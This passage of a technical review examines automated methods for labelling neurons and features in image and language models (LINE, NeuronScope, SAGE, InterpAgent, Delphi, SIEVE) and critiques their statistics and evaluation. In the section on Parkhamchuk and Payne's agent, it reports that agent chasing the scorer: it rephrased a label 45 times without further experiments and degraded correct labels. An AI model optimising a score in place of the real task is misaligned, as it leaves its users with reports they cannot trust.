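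The high AUC and the low correlation are compatible. For a high AUC, generated images of the concept only have to activate the neuron more than most photographs do. The correlation covers every photograph in the dataset, and hardly any of them show the concept. If a share $f$ of the photographs show it, and their average activation is $d$ standard deviations above that of the rest, the correlation between the label and the activations is

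$$r = d\sqrt{f(1-f)}$$

An ImageNet class makes up one photograph in a thousand. If its photographs activate a neuron 3.71 standard deviations more than the rest do, which is LINE's average MAD on generated images, $r$ is only 0.12 even if someone marks every photograph correctly. LINE's figure may be lower because of SigLIP's errors and because real photographs activate the neuron less than generated ones do.

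A rare concept can still give a high correlation. For a neuron active only on that one class, $d$ would be about 32 and $r$ would be 1. The activations of the neurons that LINE labels must therefore vary widely on photographs unrelated to the label.

LINE had the highest average correlation of the methods Zaigrajew and colleagues tested, but that average was only 0.047, which is weak support for their conclusion that its labels fit the full range of activations. Describe-and-Dissect, which captions cropped images and never revises its labels, had higher correlations than LINE on both networks trained on scenes. In three of the six networks, LINE's revised labels had lower correlations than its best starting names.

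Joining the three best concepts on the scoreboard with "and" raised the average correlation from 0.047 to 0.072, a much larger gain than the 0.002 from all the rounds of revision. For neuron 1255, the combined label would include "pool table". The team kept the single label as its main method because combined labels can be complicated or consist of synonyms.

### A different generator and the removal of objects

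LINE and CoSy both use Stable Diffusion XL, so LINE might find concepts that suit this particular generator. When LINE used FLUX.1 instead, its AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.93. The correlation, which involves no generated images, hardly changed. The shared generator therefore explains little of LINE's lead over CLIP-Dissect, but the 0.02 drop is two-fifths of the 0.05 that revision added.

In another test, the team used an image-editing model to remove the labelled object from photographs that activated the neuron strongly. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the matching neuron's activation almost to zero, while removing a barometer had a smaller effect on its neuron.

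These are good examples, but the editor sometimes left the object in place or changed other parts of the picture. It could also change the resolution, which the team suspects lowers activations by itself. The test has no control that removes an unrelated object from the same photographs, which would show how much of the drop comes from the editing. Even a clean removal can't show whether a neuron responds to steam trains specifically or to trains in general, because removing a steam train removes both.

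### Searching with gradients

Some methods search for a prompt by following gradients, which requires access to the network's weights. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) has a language model fill in the blanks of a sentence and a diffusion model draw the completed sentence. It then adjusts the language model's input so that the images activate the chosen neuron or class more strongly. This takes about ten minutes per class.

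Unlike LINE, DEXTER guards against luck by averaging a word's results over every attempt that used it before making that word its new target. A word tried only once can still be chosen by luck.

In Zaigrajew and colleagues' comparison, LINE's images activated neurons more than DEXTER's did on average, but LINE's labels were not always more plausible. For one neuron that matters for recognising jeeps, DEXTER produced "truck" and LINE produced "European fire salamander". The salamander may share a colour or pattern with whatever the neuron responds to, but the label would mislead most readers.

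### NeuronScope: a label for each meaning

LINE returned only "weightlifting" for neuron 1255 and dropped "pool table". Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, try to avoid this kind of loss in language models by writing a separate label for each of a neuron's meanings. They use OpenAI's model GPT-4o to write the labels, and the method has three stages:

1. GPT-4o reads the texts that activate the neuron most and drafts descriptions that include every plausible pattern. It then splits the drafts into single conditions, each written as a sentence such as "This neuron activates when ...".
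2. Another model turns each sentence into a vector, so that sentences with similar meanings lie close together. A clustering algorithm groups them, and the sentence nearest the centre of each group becomes a candidate label.
3. GPT-4o sees the earlier versions of a label with their scores and writes eight new versions. NeuronScope keeps the best one and repeats this for up to five rounds.

NeuronScope computes the simulation score with a trained Llama model as the simulator, using texts that GPT-4o did not see when it wrote the drafts.

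The second stage groups GPT-4o's sentences, not the texts that activated the neuron, so the number of meanings it finds depends partly on how GPT-4o phrased its drafts. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B received three labels: the town name "Rolla", towns known for a notable institution, and towns anywhere in the world. The third label covers the first two, so the three labels are not evidence of three unrelated meanings.

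A meaning can also disappear between the first draft and the final labels. For another Llama neuron, GPT-4o's first draft described words such as "calculate" and "compute", but none of the six final labels mentions calculation. The draft may have been wrong, or the clustering may have dropped a real meaning. The scores don't show which happened, because NeuronScope starts scoring only after it has chosen one sentence from each group.

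### What five rounds of refinement gained

Liu and colleagues labelled 200 neurons in each of four layers of three language models. Refinement raised the average simulation score in all twelve layers, by 0.05 to 0.10. In layer 5, for example, it rose from 0.453 to 0.508 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.489 to 0.589 for Qwen3-4B.

Some of this gain may be luck, because NeuronScope chose the original label without using its score, while the refined label is the best-scoring of as many as 40 new versions. The paper doesn't describe testing the winner on a separate set of texts, so a label that happened to suit the scoring texts keeps its advantage.

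Choi and colleagues had run such a check on their labels for Llama's neurons, and the winning labels scored 0.04 lower on new excerpts. A drop of the same size would remove about three quarters of NeuronScope's gain for Llama and two fifths of its gain for Qwen. The two methods differ, so NeuronScope's actual drop could be smaller or larger.

There is little evidence that five rounds are enough. Liu and colleagues took five neurons from each of four Llama layers and plotted each layer's average score over five rounds. They concluded that improvement becomes marginal after about five rounds, but they reported no scores beyond the fifth, so we can't tell how much a sixth or tenth round would have added. An average over five neurons can also look flat while one of them is still improving.

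Zaigrajew and colleagues ran LINE for longer, with 20 rounds on 100 random neurons from two networks. The best score rose quickly until round 5 or 6, then steadily until about round 15, and gained little after that. A five-round run would have missed the steady rise, and LINE's default of ten rounds stops partway through it.

### What a plateau proves

LINE's curve shows the best score so far, which after $t$ candidates is

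$$B_t = \max(s_1, s_2, \dots, s_t)$$

This value can't fall, because a bad proposal leaves it unchanged. It levels off when the search stops finding anything better, which can happen for several reasons.

The score may stop rising because the label is already as good as any other, or because the search keeps trying similar concepts, as it did with bars and weights for neuron 1255. LINE's instructions make the second explanation likely, since each new concept has to relate to the best ones so far. Restarting from different concepts would test this better than adding rounds to the same run.

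LINE's search can miss a simple answer, as it did for one neuron in a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. Its two best concepts were "cab" and "rapeseed", and it chose "cab", which had an AUC of only 0.57. CLIP-Dissect's label, "yellow", had an AUC of 0.84. Taxis and rapeseed fields are both often yellow, but Llama's summary of the best concepts was about vehicles.

The best score can also plateau when revision has not improved the explanations. Suppose all the candidates are equally good and their scores differ only by luck. After $t$ candidates, each is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance that the latest one has set a new record is $1/t$, or one in five for the fifth candidate and one in twenty for the twentieth. The curve flattens because new records become rarer.

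### Why the best score is too high

Luck also raises the winning score itself. Suppose that 20 concepts activate a neuron equally on average, and that the activation varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 1. An average over five images then has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.45. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of 20 is expected to be 1.87 standard deviations above the true average. The winner's score is therefore too high by about

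$$1.87 \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.84$$

The excess grows with the number of candidates and shrinks with the number of images:

| Candidates | Excess with 5 images each | Excess with 50 images each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 15 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.84 | 0.26 |

With five images each, the excess rises quickly over the first five candidates, more slowly up to 15, and very little after that. LINE's published curve has much the same shape. Chance alone would produce a similar curve, so the shape is no evidence that the search is working. LINE's gains can't be luck alone, though, because its final labels also had a higher AUC than its starting names on CoSy's separate set of images.

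The calculation assumes that the candidates are equally good. If one concept is far better than the rest, luck plays little part in its selection and its score is less inflated. "Weightlifting" scored 0.58 higher than "pool table", and whether that difference is reliable depends on how much the activations vary between images of the same concept.

The remedy that needs the fewest extra images is to test only the winning candidate again on new ones. Drawing more images for every candidate would take four times as many to halve the excess, and drawing images is already the most demanding part of a run. LINE draws up to 105 images per run, so another 50 for the winner would add about half. LINE would have to change its random seed for this test, because otherwise it would draw the same five images first and get the same result.

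A label can score well on one set of images and badly on another. For another neuron in the scene-trained ResNet-18, LINE's five images of "swim suit" had an average activation of 5.52, about twice the level that only 1 per cent of dataset images exceed. On CoSy's images, the label had an AUC of 0.42, which is worse than chance. The labels "swimwear" and "swimsuit" from the other methods also did badly, so the cause is probably how the generator drew swimwear for CoSy, not luck in LINE's five images. Either way, the score LINE used to choose the label did not predict how the label would do on other images.

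### A search that can prove its optimum

A search can be guaranteed to find the best label if the list of possible labels is finite and each has an exact score. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) do this for labels that are logical formulas, such as "(cat or car) and white". The concepts come from a dataset that marks where each one appears, and the score is the IoU between the regions that fit the formula and those where the neuron is most active.

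Joining up to three of 1,198 concepts with "or", "and" or "and not" gives about 15 billion possible formulas. Earlier researchers therefore used beam search, which keeps the best few partial formulas, typically five, extends each in every possible way, and again keeps the best few. This is fast, but it can discard a partial formula that would have led to the best complete one.

La Rosa and Gilpin's algorithm discards a partial formula only when no extension of it can win. Let $|A|$ be the number of locations where the neuron is active. A formula covers $I$ of these and also $E$ locations where the neuron is inactive. Then

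$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{I}{|A| + E}$$

For each partial formula, the algorithm calculates the largest $I$ and the smallest $E$ that any extension could have, which together give an upper limit on the IoU. Suppose a neuron is active at 100 locations, and every extension of a partial formula covers at most 30 of them and at least 200 other locations. No extension can then have an IoU above $30/300 = 0.10$. If the algorithm has already found a formula with an IoU of 0.12, it can skip all of these extensions. It extends the most promising formulas first and stops when no remaining formula could beat the best one found.

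The time this takes depends on the concepts. La Rosa and Gilpin measured it on 50 neurons of a ResNet, in seconds per neuron:

| Concepts in the dataset | Optimal search | Ordinary beam search | Beam search guided by the new limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, no overlaps | 0.08 | 2.8 | 0.17 |
| 847, no overlaps | 91 | 450 | 12 |
| 1,198, frequent overlaps | 5,768 | 5,929 | 123 |

With overlapping concepts, finding a proven optimum takes about an hour and a half per neuron, compared with two minutes for the guided beam search. Overlaps slow the algorithm because it can't count the covered locations exactly until it evaluates the full formula, so its limits are looser and it can skip less.

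On the dataset with overlaps, beam search missed the optimal formula for 9 per cent of neurons in a ResNet, 23 per cent in AlexNet and 39 per cent in DenseNet. For those neurons, the optimal formulas scored only slightly higher, raising the average IoU from 0.073 to 0.077 in the ResNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 in DenseNet.

Formulas with similar scores can differ in meaning. In one case, beam search produced "(table or sink) and white", with an IoU of 0.036, whereas the optimum was "(white and table) or sink", with 0.040. Only the first formula requires the sink to be white. Beam search also produced "(ball pit or flower) and not dining room", which seems to imply that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but the dataset contains no ball pit in a dining room. The optimal search found a formula with the same IoU that applied the exception only to flowers, which do appear in dining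 rooms in the dataset.

The formula is guaranteed to be optimal only for the chosen concepts, dataset, formula length and score. Within those limits, a longer search could not find a better one, but if the concept list lacks the right word, the formula will lack it too. LINE can't guarantee an optimal label, because it chooses from free text and its scores depend on which images the generator produces.

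A proven optimum can also be a poor description. DenseNet's average of 0.041 is barely above 0.04, the lenient minimum that Bau and colleagues used for accepting a label in 2017. The optimal search is slowest for neurons whose best formula falls below that minimum, because many formulas fit them about equally badly. La Rosa and Gilpin see little point in finding the optimum for these neurons. They suggest running beam search first and using the optimal search only on neurons that beam search shows to be interpretable.

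## SAGE: accepting, rejecting or refining a label in a language model

LINE and NeuronScope return the best label they have found, even if every candidate was poor. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an agent that labels features in language models, can reject a candidate. It tests several labels side by side and gives each one a verdict after every test. Han, Xu and colleagues criticise the automatic labels on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, because different language models often label the same feature differently and because the site gives only one label even for a feature that responds to several unrelated things.

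### The four verdicts

OpenAI's GPT-5 does all of SAGE's writing and judging. The procedure for one feature is:

1. GPT-5 reads the ten texts on Neuronpedia that activate the feature most and proposes four candidate labels. The prompt asks for specific claims, such as "English -tion suffixes" instead of "English words", and for at least one claim about what does not activate the feature.
2. For each candidate, GPT-5 writes a test text that should activate the feature strongly if the candidate is right.
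3. The model under study processes the text, and SAGE records the feature's activation.
4. GPT-5 compares the activation with the prediction and chooses one of the four verdicts below.
5. SAGE repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has accepted or rejected every candidate, or until the turns run out.
6. GPT-5 reviews the evidence and combines the accepted candidates into a final label.

| Verdict | Test result | What happens next |
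|---|---|---|
| Accept | strong activation, as predicted | the candidate goes into the final label |
| Reject | repeated tests give no meaningful activation or keep contradicting the candidate | SAGE drops the candidate |
| Refine | the activation partly matches the prediction | GPT-5 rewrites the candidate and the test text |
| Refute | the activation directly contradicts the prediction | SAGE keeps the candidate and tries a different test text |

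The name "refute" is confusing because a candidate label that gets this verdict is kept. This prevents one badly written test from eliminating a good label, a problem MAIA also had when its image edits failed.

If SAGE accepts several candidates that don't overlap, the final label lists them as separate meanings. The label for one feature in Qwen3-4b, a small open language model, listed two. The first was the word "amnesty", except in "Amnesty International". The second covered "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong", but not similar words such as "Amsterdam" and "hamster".

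### From "n't" to "can't"

Neuronpedia's label for another Qwen3-4b feature was "English negative contractions using 'n't'". SAGE tested this label with texts containing "won't" and "don't", and the feature's activation was zero on both. The final label describes the feature as a detector for the ending of "can't".

SAGE used a different kind of near miss to test a feature in the model Gemma 2 2B. The feature's Neuronpedia label was about multithreading, where programs use "locks" to stop two processes from changing the same data. SAGE confirmed that the feature responds to such locks in Python, C++ and Java, then tried "He turned the lock on the door." The feature stayed inactive, so the final label excludes ordinary uses of "lock".

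The extra precision can make a label hard to use. The full label for the "can't" feature also includes "moderate activations with occasional spillover", without specifying which words receive the spillover. A reader can't test that part, because almost any stray activation would fit it.

### What "accept" requires

In SAGE, a model judges whether to accept a label. Han and colleagues say that the activation must be strong and match the prediction, but they set no value for "strong". Their appendix gives a threshold of half the highest activation in the ten starting texts, but they use it only to evaluate finished labels. The appendix includes the prompts for the first candidates and the final review, but not the one that produces the verdicts.

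SAGE's closest thing to a numerical requirement is in the review prompt, which tells GPT-5 to check that each candidate has had at least two or three tests and to look for gaps and contradictions in the evidence. GPT-5 can then request up to three more tests per candidate. After three reviews, SAGE writes the final label even if GPT-5 still rates the evidence insufficient.

Two or three tests are enough to expose a badly wrong label, but they seldom expose a slightly wrong one. Suppose that a third of the sentences GPT-5 writes for the "n't" label use "can't". The chance that three independent tests all support the label is then $(1/3)^3$, or about 4 per cent. If a label is right for nine tenths of the texts it covers, the chance that all three tests support it is $0.9^3$, or 73 per cent, and a 95 per cent chance of finding an exception would require 29 tests.

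The published rules also make a label easier to accept than to reject, because rejection takes repeated failures while the acceptance rule mentions only a strong activation on a test text. That text should activate the feature if the label is right, so the loop has some of the confirmation bias found in MAIA. SAGE reduces this bias by testing rival candidates, including one about what leaves the feature inactive.

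### Results on 120 features

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's one-shot method, using GPT-5 for both. They drew ten random features from each of four layers in three models, and used two scores:

- Generative accuracy is a form of generation scoring. It is the share of sentences written from the label that activate the feature above the threshold from the appendix.
- Predictive accuracy is the simulation score under another name, computed on new texts with high, medium and low activations.

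Each cell gives the one-shot score and then SAGE's:

| Model and layer | Generative accuracy | Predictive accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b, layer 3 | 0.26 → 0.59 | 0.62 → 0.80 |
| GPT-OSS-20b, layer 7 | 0.57 → 0.77 | 0.60 → 0.71 |
| GPT-OSS-20b, layer 11 | 0.30 → 0.52 | 0.67 → 0.71 |
| GPT-OSS-20b, layer 23 | 0.12 → 0.67 | 0.52 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4b, layer 3 | 0.22 → 0.54 | 0.68 → 0.72 |
| Qwen3-4b, layer 7 | 0.25 → 0.54 | 0.64 → 0.66 |
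| Qwen3-4b, layer 11 | 0.12 → 0.23 | 0.65 → 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4b, layer 23 | 0.09 → 0.28 | 0.65 → 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 3 | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.68 → 0.83 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 7 | 0.30 → 0.80 | 0.65 → 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 11 | 0.36 → 0.56 | 0.70 → 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 23 | 0.28 → 0.56 | 0.64 → 0.67 |

Averaged over the twelve layers, generative accuracy rises from 0.30 to 0.59 with SAGE, but predictive accuracy rises only from 0.64 to 0.71. Han and colleagues conclude that both methods describe existing activations adequately and that SAGE's labels have greater causal validity. A simpler explanation is that generative accuracy repeats a test SAGE already uses to choose labels. SAGE keeps a candidate if text written from it activates the feature, and the evaluation then checks whether more text written from the label does the same. SAGE's final output also includes examples that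 reliably activate the feature, and generative accuracy doesn't penalise a label for covering only those.

Predictive accuracy may understate how much SAGE gains from near misses. Han and colleagues don't mention scoring labels on any texts where the feature is inactive. If the scoring texts include no near misses, a label as broad as "n't" can score as well as "can't".

The low scores for Qwen3-4b are more informative about the verdicts. At layer 11, only 23 per cent of the sentences written from SAGE's labels activated the feature above the threshold, although the labels had been through the whole loop. GPT-5 may have accepted weaker activations than the evaluation did, or the labels may have fitted only the texts SAGE had tried. Han and colleagues don't report how often SAGE gave each verdict or how many candidates ran out of turns, which would help to distinguish between these explanations.

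With ten features per layer, one feature that goes from 0 to 1 raises the average by 0.1, so the rise from 0.12 to 0.23 at that layer could come from one or two features. The overall direction is more reliable, since generative accuracy rose in all twelve layers. Han and colleagues report no repeated runs of SAGE on the same feature, so it is unclear whether SAGE also produces the inconsistent labels they criticize.

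The only ablation varies a setting called $k$. Predictive accuracy was 0.648 at the lowest setting, 0.664 at $k = 10$ and 0.667 at $k = 15$, which used 19 per cent more tokens than $k = 10$. Han and colleagues chose 10 because raising $k$ to 15 improved accuracy so little. They describe $k$ here as the number of initial labels, but elsewhere it is the number of starting texts, and the number of labels is four. An ablation that removed the tests and kept the four candidates would have been more useful. Without one, readers cannot tell how much of the gain comes from testing labels and how much from GPT-5 writing longer and more varied ones.

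### InterpAgent and its seven measures

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) replaces the verdicts with a ranking. Its system, InterpAgent, can also search for features worth labelling. If a user asks for features related to Spanish, InterpAgent runs prompts in several languages through the model and selects the features whose activations are reliably higher on the Spanish prompts.

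To label a feature, InterpAgent starts with one or more candidates. For each, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that should not, then records the activations. It scores the candidate on seven measures:

| Measure | What it is based on |
|---|---|
| Detection | a model's guesses about which of ten texts activate the feature |
| Fuzzing | a model's judgement of whether highlighted tokens fit the label |
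| "Surprisal AUROC" | a model's ratings of how well active and inactive texts fit the label |
| Embedding similarity | how much closer the label is in meaning to active texts than to inactive ones |
| Judge score | a model's rating of how well the label describes the top examples |
| p-value | how likely a gap in activation this large would be by chance |
| Cohen's d | the size of that gap, in units of the activations' spread |

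InterpAgent ranks the candidates on each measure and averages the ranks. It then revises according to the weakest measure. A poor detection score suggests the label is too broad, while a poor fuzzing score suggests it relies on incidental words. New versions must differ from earlier ones in meaning and structure.

For one Gemma feature, the one-shot label described expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. All four revisions added that the text is informal French. The best revision had a Cohen's d of 2.53, compared with zero for the original label, so it included something the original had missed.

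The same example shows how noisy the measures are. The four revisions mean almost the same thing, yet their values of d range from −0.72 to 2.53, and their fuzzing scores are 0.75 for one and zero for the other three. The definition of fuzzing may be part of the problem. According to the appendix, InterpAgent highlights one or two random tokens in an active text and counts how often the model accepts them as the cause of the activation. A precise label should often lead the model to reject these tokens, which lowers the score.

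InterpAgent can also report more than one meaning for a feature. For another feature, the explanations "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research and methodologies" both remained competitive after revision, so it flagged the feature as polysemantic and kept both.

### Stopping at a number

InterpAgent stops early when three conditions hold: the top label has stayed the same over consecutive rounds, its average rank has improved by less than 0.5, and new controls have produced no more counterexamples. The first two conditions depend only on how the candidates rank against each other, so a poor label can meet them if the other candidates are worse. The third tests the label itself, as long as the controls include near misses.

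The system's published instructions also require at least 80 per cent accuracy on the test prompts and 85 per cent confidence. A language model acting as critic gives the confidence figure, but the accuracy figure is based on measured activations. It is stricter than anything SAGE requires for acceptance. By default the loop ends after three rounds, even if the label has not met the standard.

With 24 prompts, a label needs at least 20 correct predictions to reach the 80 per cent threshold. A label whose true accuracy is 70 per cent has an 11 per cent chance of doing so in one round. Each further round with fresh prompts raises the chance that it passes at least once, to about 30 per cent over three rounds if its accuracy stays the same.

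Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, deals with this problem for a different claim, that a feature is causally necessary. The method compares paired runs with and without the feature and keeps a running measure of the evidence, $E_t$. If the claim is false, then for any chosen error rate $\alpha$

$$P\left(E_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ at any time}\right) \le \alpha$$

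A researcher can therefore check $E_t$ after every test and stop when it reaches 20, with at most a 5 per cent risk of a false positive.

The same kind of rule could test whether more than 80 per cent of the texts that fit a label activate the feature. $E$ starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.2 whenever a text activates the feature and by 0.2 whenever one doesn't. If the true share is 80 per cent or less, $E$ does not grow on average, because the average multiplier is at most $0.8 \times 1.2 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 1$. Acceptance takes 17 successes in a row, and a single failure means that nine more are needed. That is far more than SAGE's two or three tests, and it still covers only texts that fit the label. The guarantee also depends on drawing the texts at random from those the label covers, which an agent choosing its own tests doesn't do.

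### How much refinement improved InterpAgent's labels

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared a one-shot label with the labels from up to four rounds of refinement, using the same model to write both. They counted how often each kind came first in the ranking:

| Model writing the labels | Features | One-shot label best | A refined label best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
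| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

They read this as a consistent improvement, but the win rates could reflect a real gain or hardly any, because one original label competes against as many as four refined ones. If all five were equally good and their scores varied independently, a refined label would win 80 per cent of the time. Gemini's result is almost exactly that, and Claude's is only two features better. If the refined labels were close copies of each other, as in the French example, the figure expected by chance would be nearer 50 per cent. Scoring only the final label against the original on new prompts would show whether refinement improves the labels.

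Absolute accuracy is easier to interpret, but only one test reports it, and the result was modest. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ran the loop on 14 neurons of a language model trained to have very few connections, which makes its neurons easier to understand. On average, the labels predicted whether a prompt would activate the neuron with 75 per cent accuracy, below the system's standard of 80 per cent. Accuracy was 100 per cent for a neuron that responds to Python's "try/except" construction and 69 per cent for one that responds to class definitions.

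Refining a label with GPT-4o mini cost only 0.6 US cents per feature. It took 13 model calls and about three minutes, whereas a one-shot label took one call and cost 0.02 cents.

### Delphi, an agent and human experts

A third group found no gain from using an agent. In a report on the forum LessWrong about a project from autumn 2025, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared their own agent with Delphi, a software library from EleutherAI. Delphi has a language model write one label from a set of activating texts, then scores the label by detection and fuzzing. It does not revise the label, whatever the score.

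Parkhamchuk and Payne first checked Delphi's labels for 50 features from one layer of Gemma 2 2B. They wanted each label to be short, clear about its limits, true of most activations, robust to edge cases and explicit about any effect on the output. Nineteen of the 50 labels failed to meet these standards. Seven had the wrong scope, seven gave a feature's trigger when its effect would have described it better, two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long. One of the wrong labels was "short substrings", for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u".

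They designed their agent to fix these failures. It can examine both weak and strong activations, write texts that should or should not activate the feature, change one element of a text at a time, and look for counterexamples to its own label. It can also raise or lower the feature's activation while the model generates text, and score a label before revising it. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote and evaluated the labels. The agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature.

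For a human comparison, interpretability researchers wrote labels with Neuronpedia's tools, which let them test prompts and change activations. All three methods labelled the same 27 features:

| Label written by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

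Averaged over all three scores, the experts reached 68 per cent, the agent 82 and Delphi 84. The report's summary gives 58 per cent for the experts, but that is their detection score alone. The experts came last by a wide margin, and their label scored best on only one feature. The agent and Delphi each scored best on 13, so the two-point gap between those two means little.

### When the agent works for the score

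Some of the agent's labels were better than Delphi's. For one feature, Delphi's label named the preposition "on", while the agent found that the feature responds to words about television. In other runs, the agent found the right label partway through and then made it worse by revising it. On one feature, it tested four theories in five rounds, then rephrased its label 45 times without running another experiment, for a gain of 2 per cent.

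Parkhamchuk and Payne say that the agent drifted towards Delphi's style as they adjusted its instructions, because that style scored higher. It seldom used the tool for changing activations, since knowing a feature's effects doesn't raise a detection or fuzzing score. About 15 per cent of the features they examined needed a label describing their effects. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both Delphi and the agent. If the score decides when a label is good enough, a search for high scores can replace the experiments.

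### Do the features set the ceiling?

Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the human result weak evidence that the scores have a ceiling and that the features themselves may set it. A sparse autoencoder can divide one concept among several features, or leave gaps in a general feature where a more specific one activates instead, so no short label can fully describe what such a feature responds to. The best score by any method did fall as activation became more spread out across tokens, averaging 92 per cent for features with at least half their activation on a single token and 77 per cent for those with less than a tenth on any one token. Each of these groups contained only five features.

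The experts' low scores are poor support for this reading, because the scorer seems to have caused much of the problem. For one feature, Delphi's label "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5 per cent on detection, so a high score was possible. The human label, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59 per cent. The scorer probably misapplied this longer label, since it still covers every text containing "so far". Another human label did well in manual tests but scored 30.5 per cent on detection, which is worse than guessing.

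Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that qualifications in a label confuse the scorer. They found that strong activations often look tidy, but weaker ones, which make up more than 98 per cent of the total, are much noisier. A label that covers the weaker activations needs more conditions, which makes it harder for a small model to apply. This could also explain why scores fall for untidy features, even if an accurate description exists.

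The comparison covers 27 features from one layer of one model, and Parkhamchuk and Payne judged the quality of the human labels by their own criteria. It also doesn't contradict SAGE's largest gains, because nobody measured whether text written from the three sets of labels activated the features. A stronger model or human raters could score the same labels again to test whether the features or the scorer limited the results. If the experts' labels then scored higher than Delphi's, that would show the scorer had been the limit.

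## SIEVE and a study of monkey neurons: checking a label after it is written

Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent sometimes found the right label and then made it worse by revising it. Two projects from 2026 instead write each label only once, generate images from it and measure whether those images activate the neuron. SIEVE does this for image networks and discards the labels that fail. The other project labels neurons in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys and tests the labels on a computer model of each neuron.

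### Which neurons SIEVE labels

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, object to the assumption that every neuron has a function worth describing. Some neurons may be redundant, and a label for one of these could mislead people about how the network reaches its decisions. SIEVE therefore begins by deciding whether to label a neuron at all. It records the neuron's activations on a probing dataset and divides the 99th percentile, the level that only 1 per cent of images exceed, by the median:

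$$\frac{P_{99}(a)}{\mathrm{median}(a)} > \beta$$

Ji and colleagues set $\beta$ to 10. A neuron with a 99th percentile of 1.2 and a median of 0.05 has a ratio of 24, so SIEVE labels it. A neuron with the same 99th percentile but a median of 0.4 has a ratio of only 3, so it gets no label.

This rule measures how far the strongest activations exceed the ordinary ones. It doesn't check whether the images that produced the strongest activations have anything in common, so a neuron that responds strongly to twenty unrelated things can pass.

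The rule can also reject a neuron that would be easy to label. The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 photographs, 50 for each class. If a neuron has an activation of 5 on the photographs of one class and about 0.1 on everything else, its high activations make up only the top 0.1 per cent. The 99th percentile and the median are then both about 0.1, so their ratio is about 1 and SIEVE skips this highly selective neuron.

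### A label for each cluster

For each neuron that passes, SIEVE takes the 20 top-activating images and crops each to the region where the neuron is most active. It then groups the crops by visual similarity and labels each group. NeuronScope also writes several labels per neuron, but it groups a language model's sentences rather than the inputs.

SIEVE chooses the number of groups with the silhouette score, which compares each crop's average distance to its own group, $d_{\mathrm{own}}$, with its average distance to the nearest other group, $d_{\mathrm{other}}$:

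$$\frac{d_{\mathrm{other}} - d_{\mathrm{own}}}{\max(d_{\mathrm{own}}, d_{\mathrm{other}})}$$

A high average means compact, well-separated groups. The score needs at least two groups, so it can't show by itself that a neuron has only one meaning. A meaning that never appears among the 20 strongest images gets no group and no label.

CLIP then compares the crops in each group with a fixed list of concepts, and the two best matches become candidate labels. For one neuron in a vision transformer, the earlier method CLIP-Dissect gave a coarse label such as "dog", while SIEVE's labels included "short dense coat".

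### How SIEVE tests a label

An image generator draws pictures of each candidate label. SIEVE counts the share of them that activate the neuron more than 99 per cent of the probing images do. For $n$ generated images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and the 99th percentile $T$, this activation rate is

$$\mathrm{AR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[a(x_k) > T]$$

A random probing image would pass this threshold 1 per cent of the time. One neuron in a ResNet-18 had two candidate labels, both drawn from the images that activated it most strongly. Both looked plausible, but "curly dense coat" had an activation rate of 0.98 and "small round beards" only 0.26.

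SIEVE averages the rates of all the candidates and discards every label below that average. If five labels have rates of 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, the average is 0.7 and SIEVE discards the first two. It would have kept the label with a rate of 0.6 in a batch whose average was below 0.6. Whether SIEVE accepts a label therefore depends partly on the labels of other neurons, which a fixed minimum would avoid.

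Like CoSy's scores, the activation rate can't detect a label that is too narrow.

### What the 86 per cent measures

On the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, SIEVE's labels had an average activation rate of 86.3 per cent. CLIP-Dissect's had 57.9 per cent, and the other earlier methods had between 45 and 52 per cent. Ji and colleagues summarise this as a probability about 1.5 times that of the best earlier method. They also removed parts of SIEVE to see what each contributed:

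| Version of SIEVE | Average activation rate |
|---|---|
| No selection, clustering or final check | 45.6% |
| No final check | 72.9% |
| No selection | 77.9% |
| No clustering | 81.5% |
| Complete | 86.3% |

The final check adds 13 points, nearly half of SIEVE's lead over CLIP-Dissect. It raises the average by deleting low-scoring labels, without improving any of them. In the example with five labels, the average rises from 0.7 to 0.9. Ji and colleagues mention no such filter for the earlier methods, so SIEVE's score before the check, 72.9 per cent, is the fairer figure to compare with CLIP-Dissect's 57.9. Even that comparison favours SIEVE, which had already skipped the neurons that failed its selection rule.

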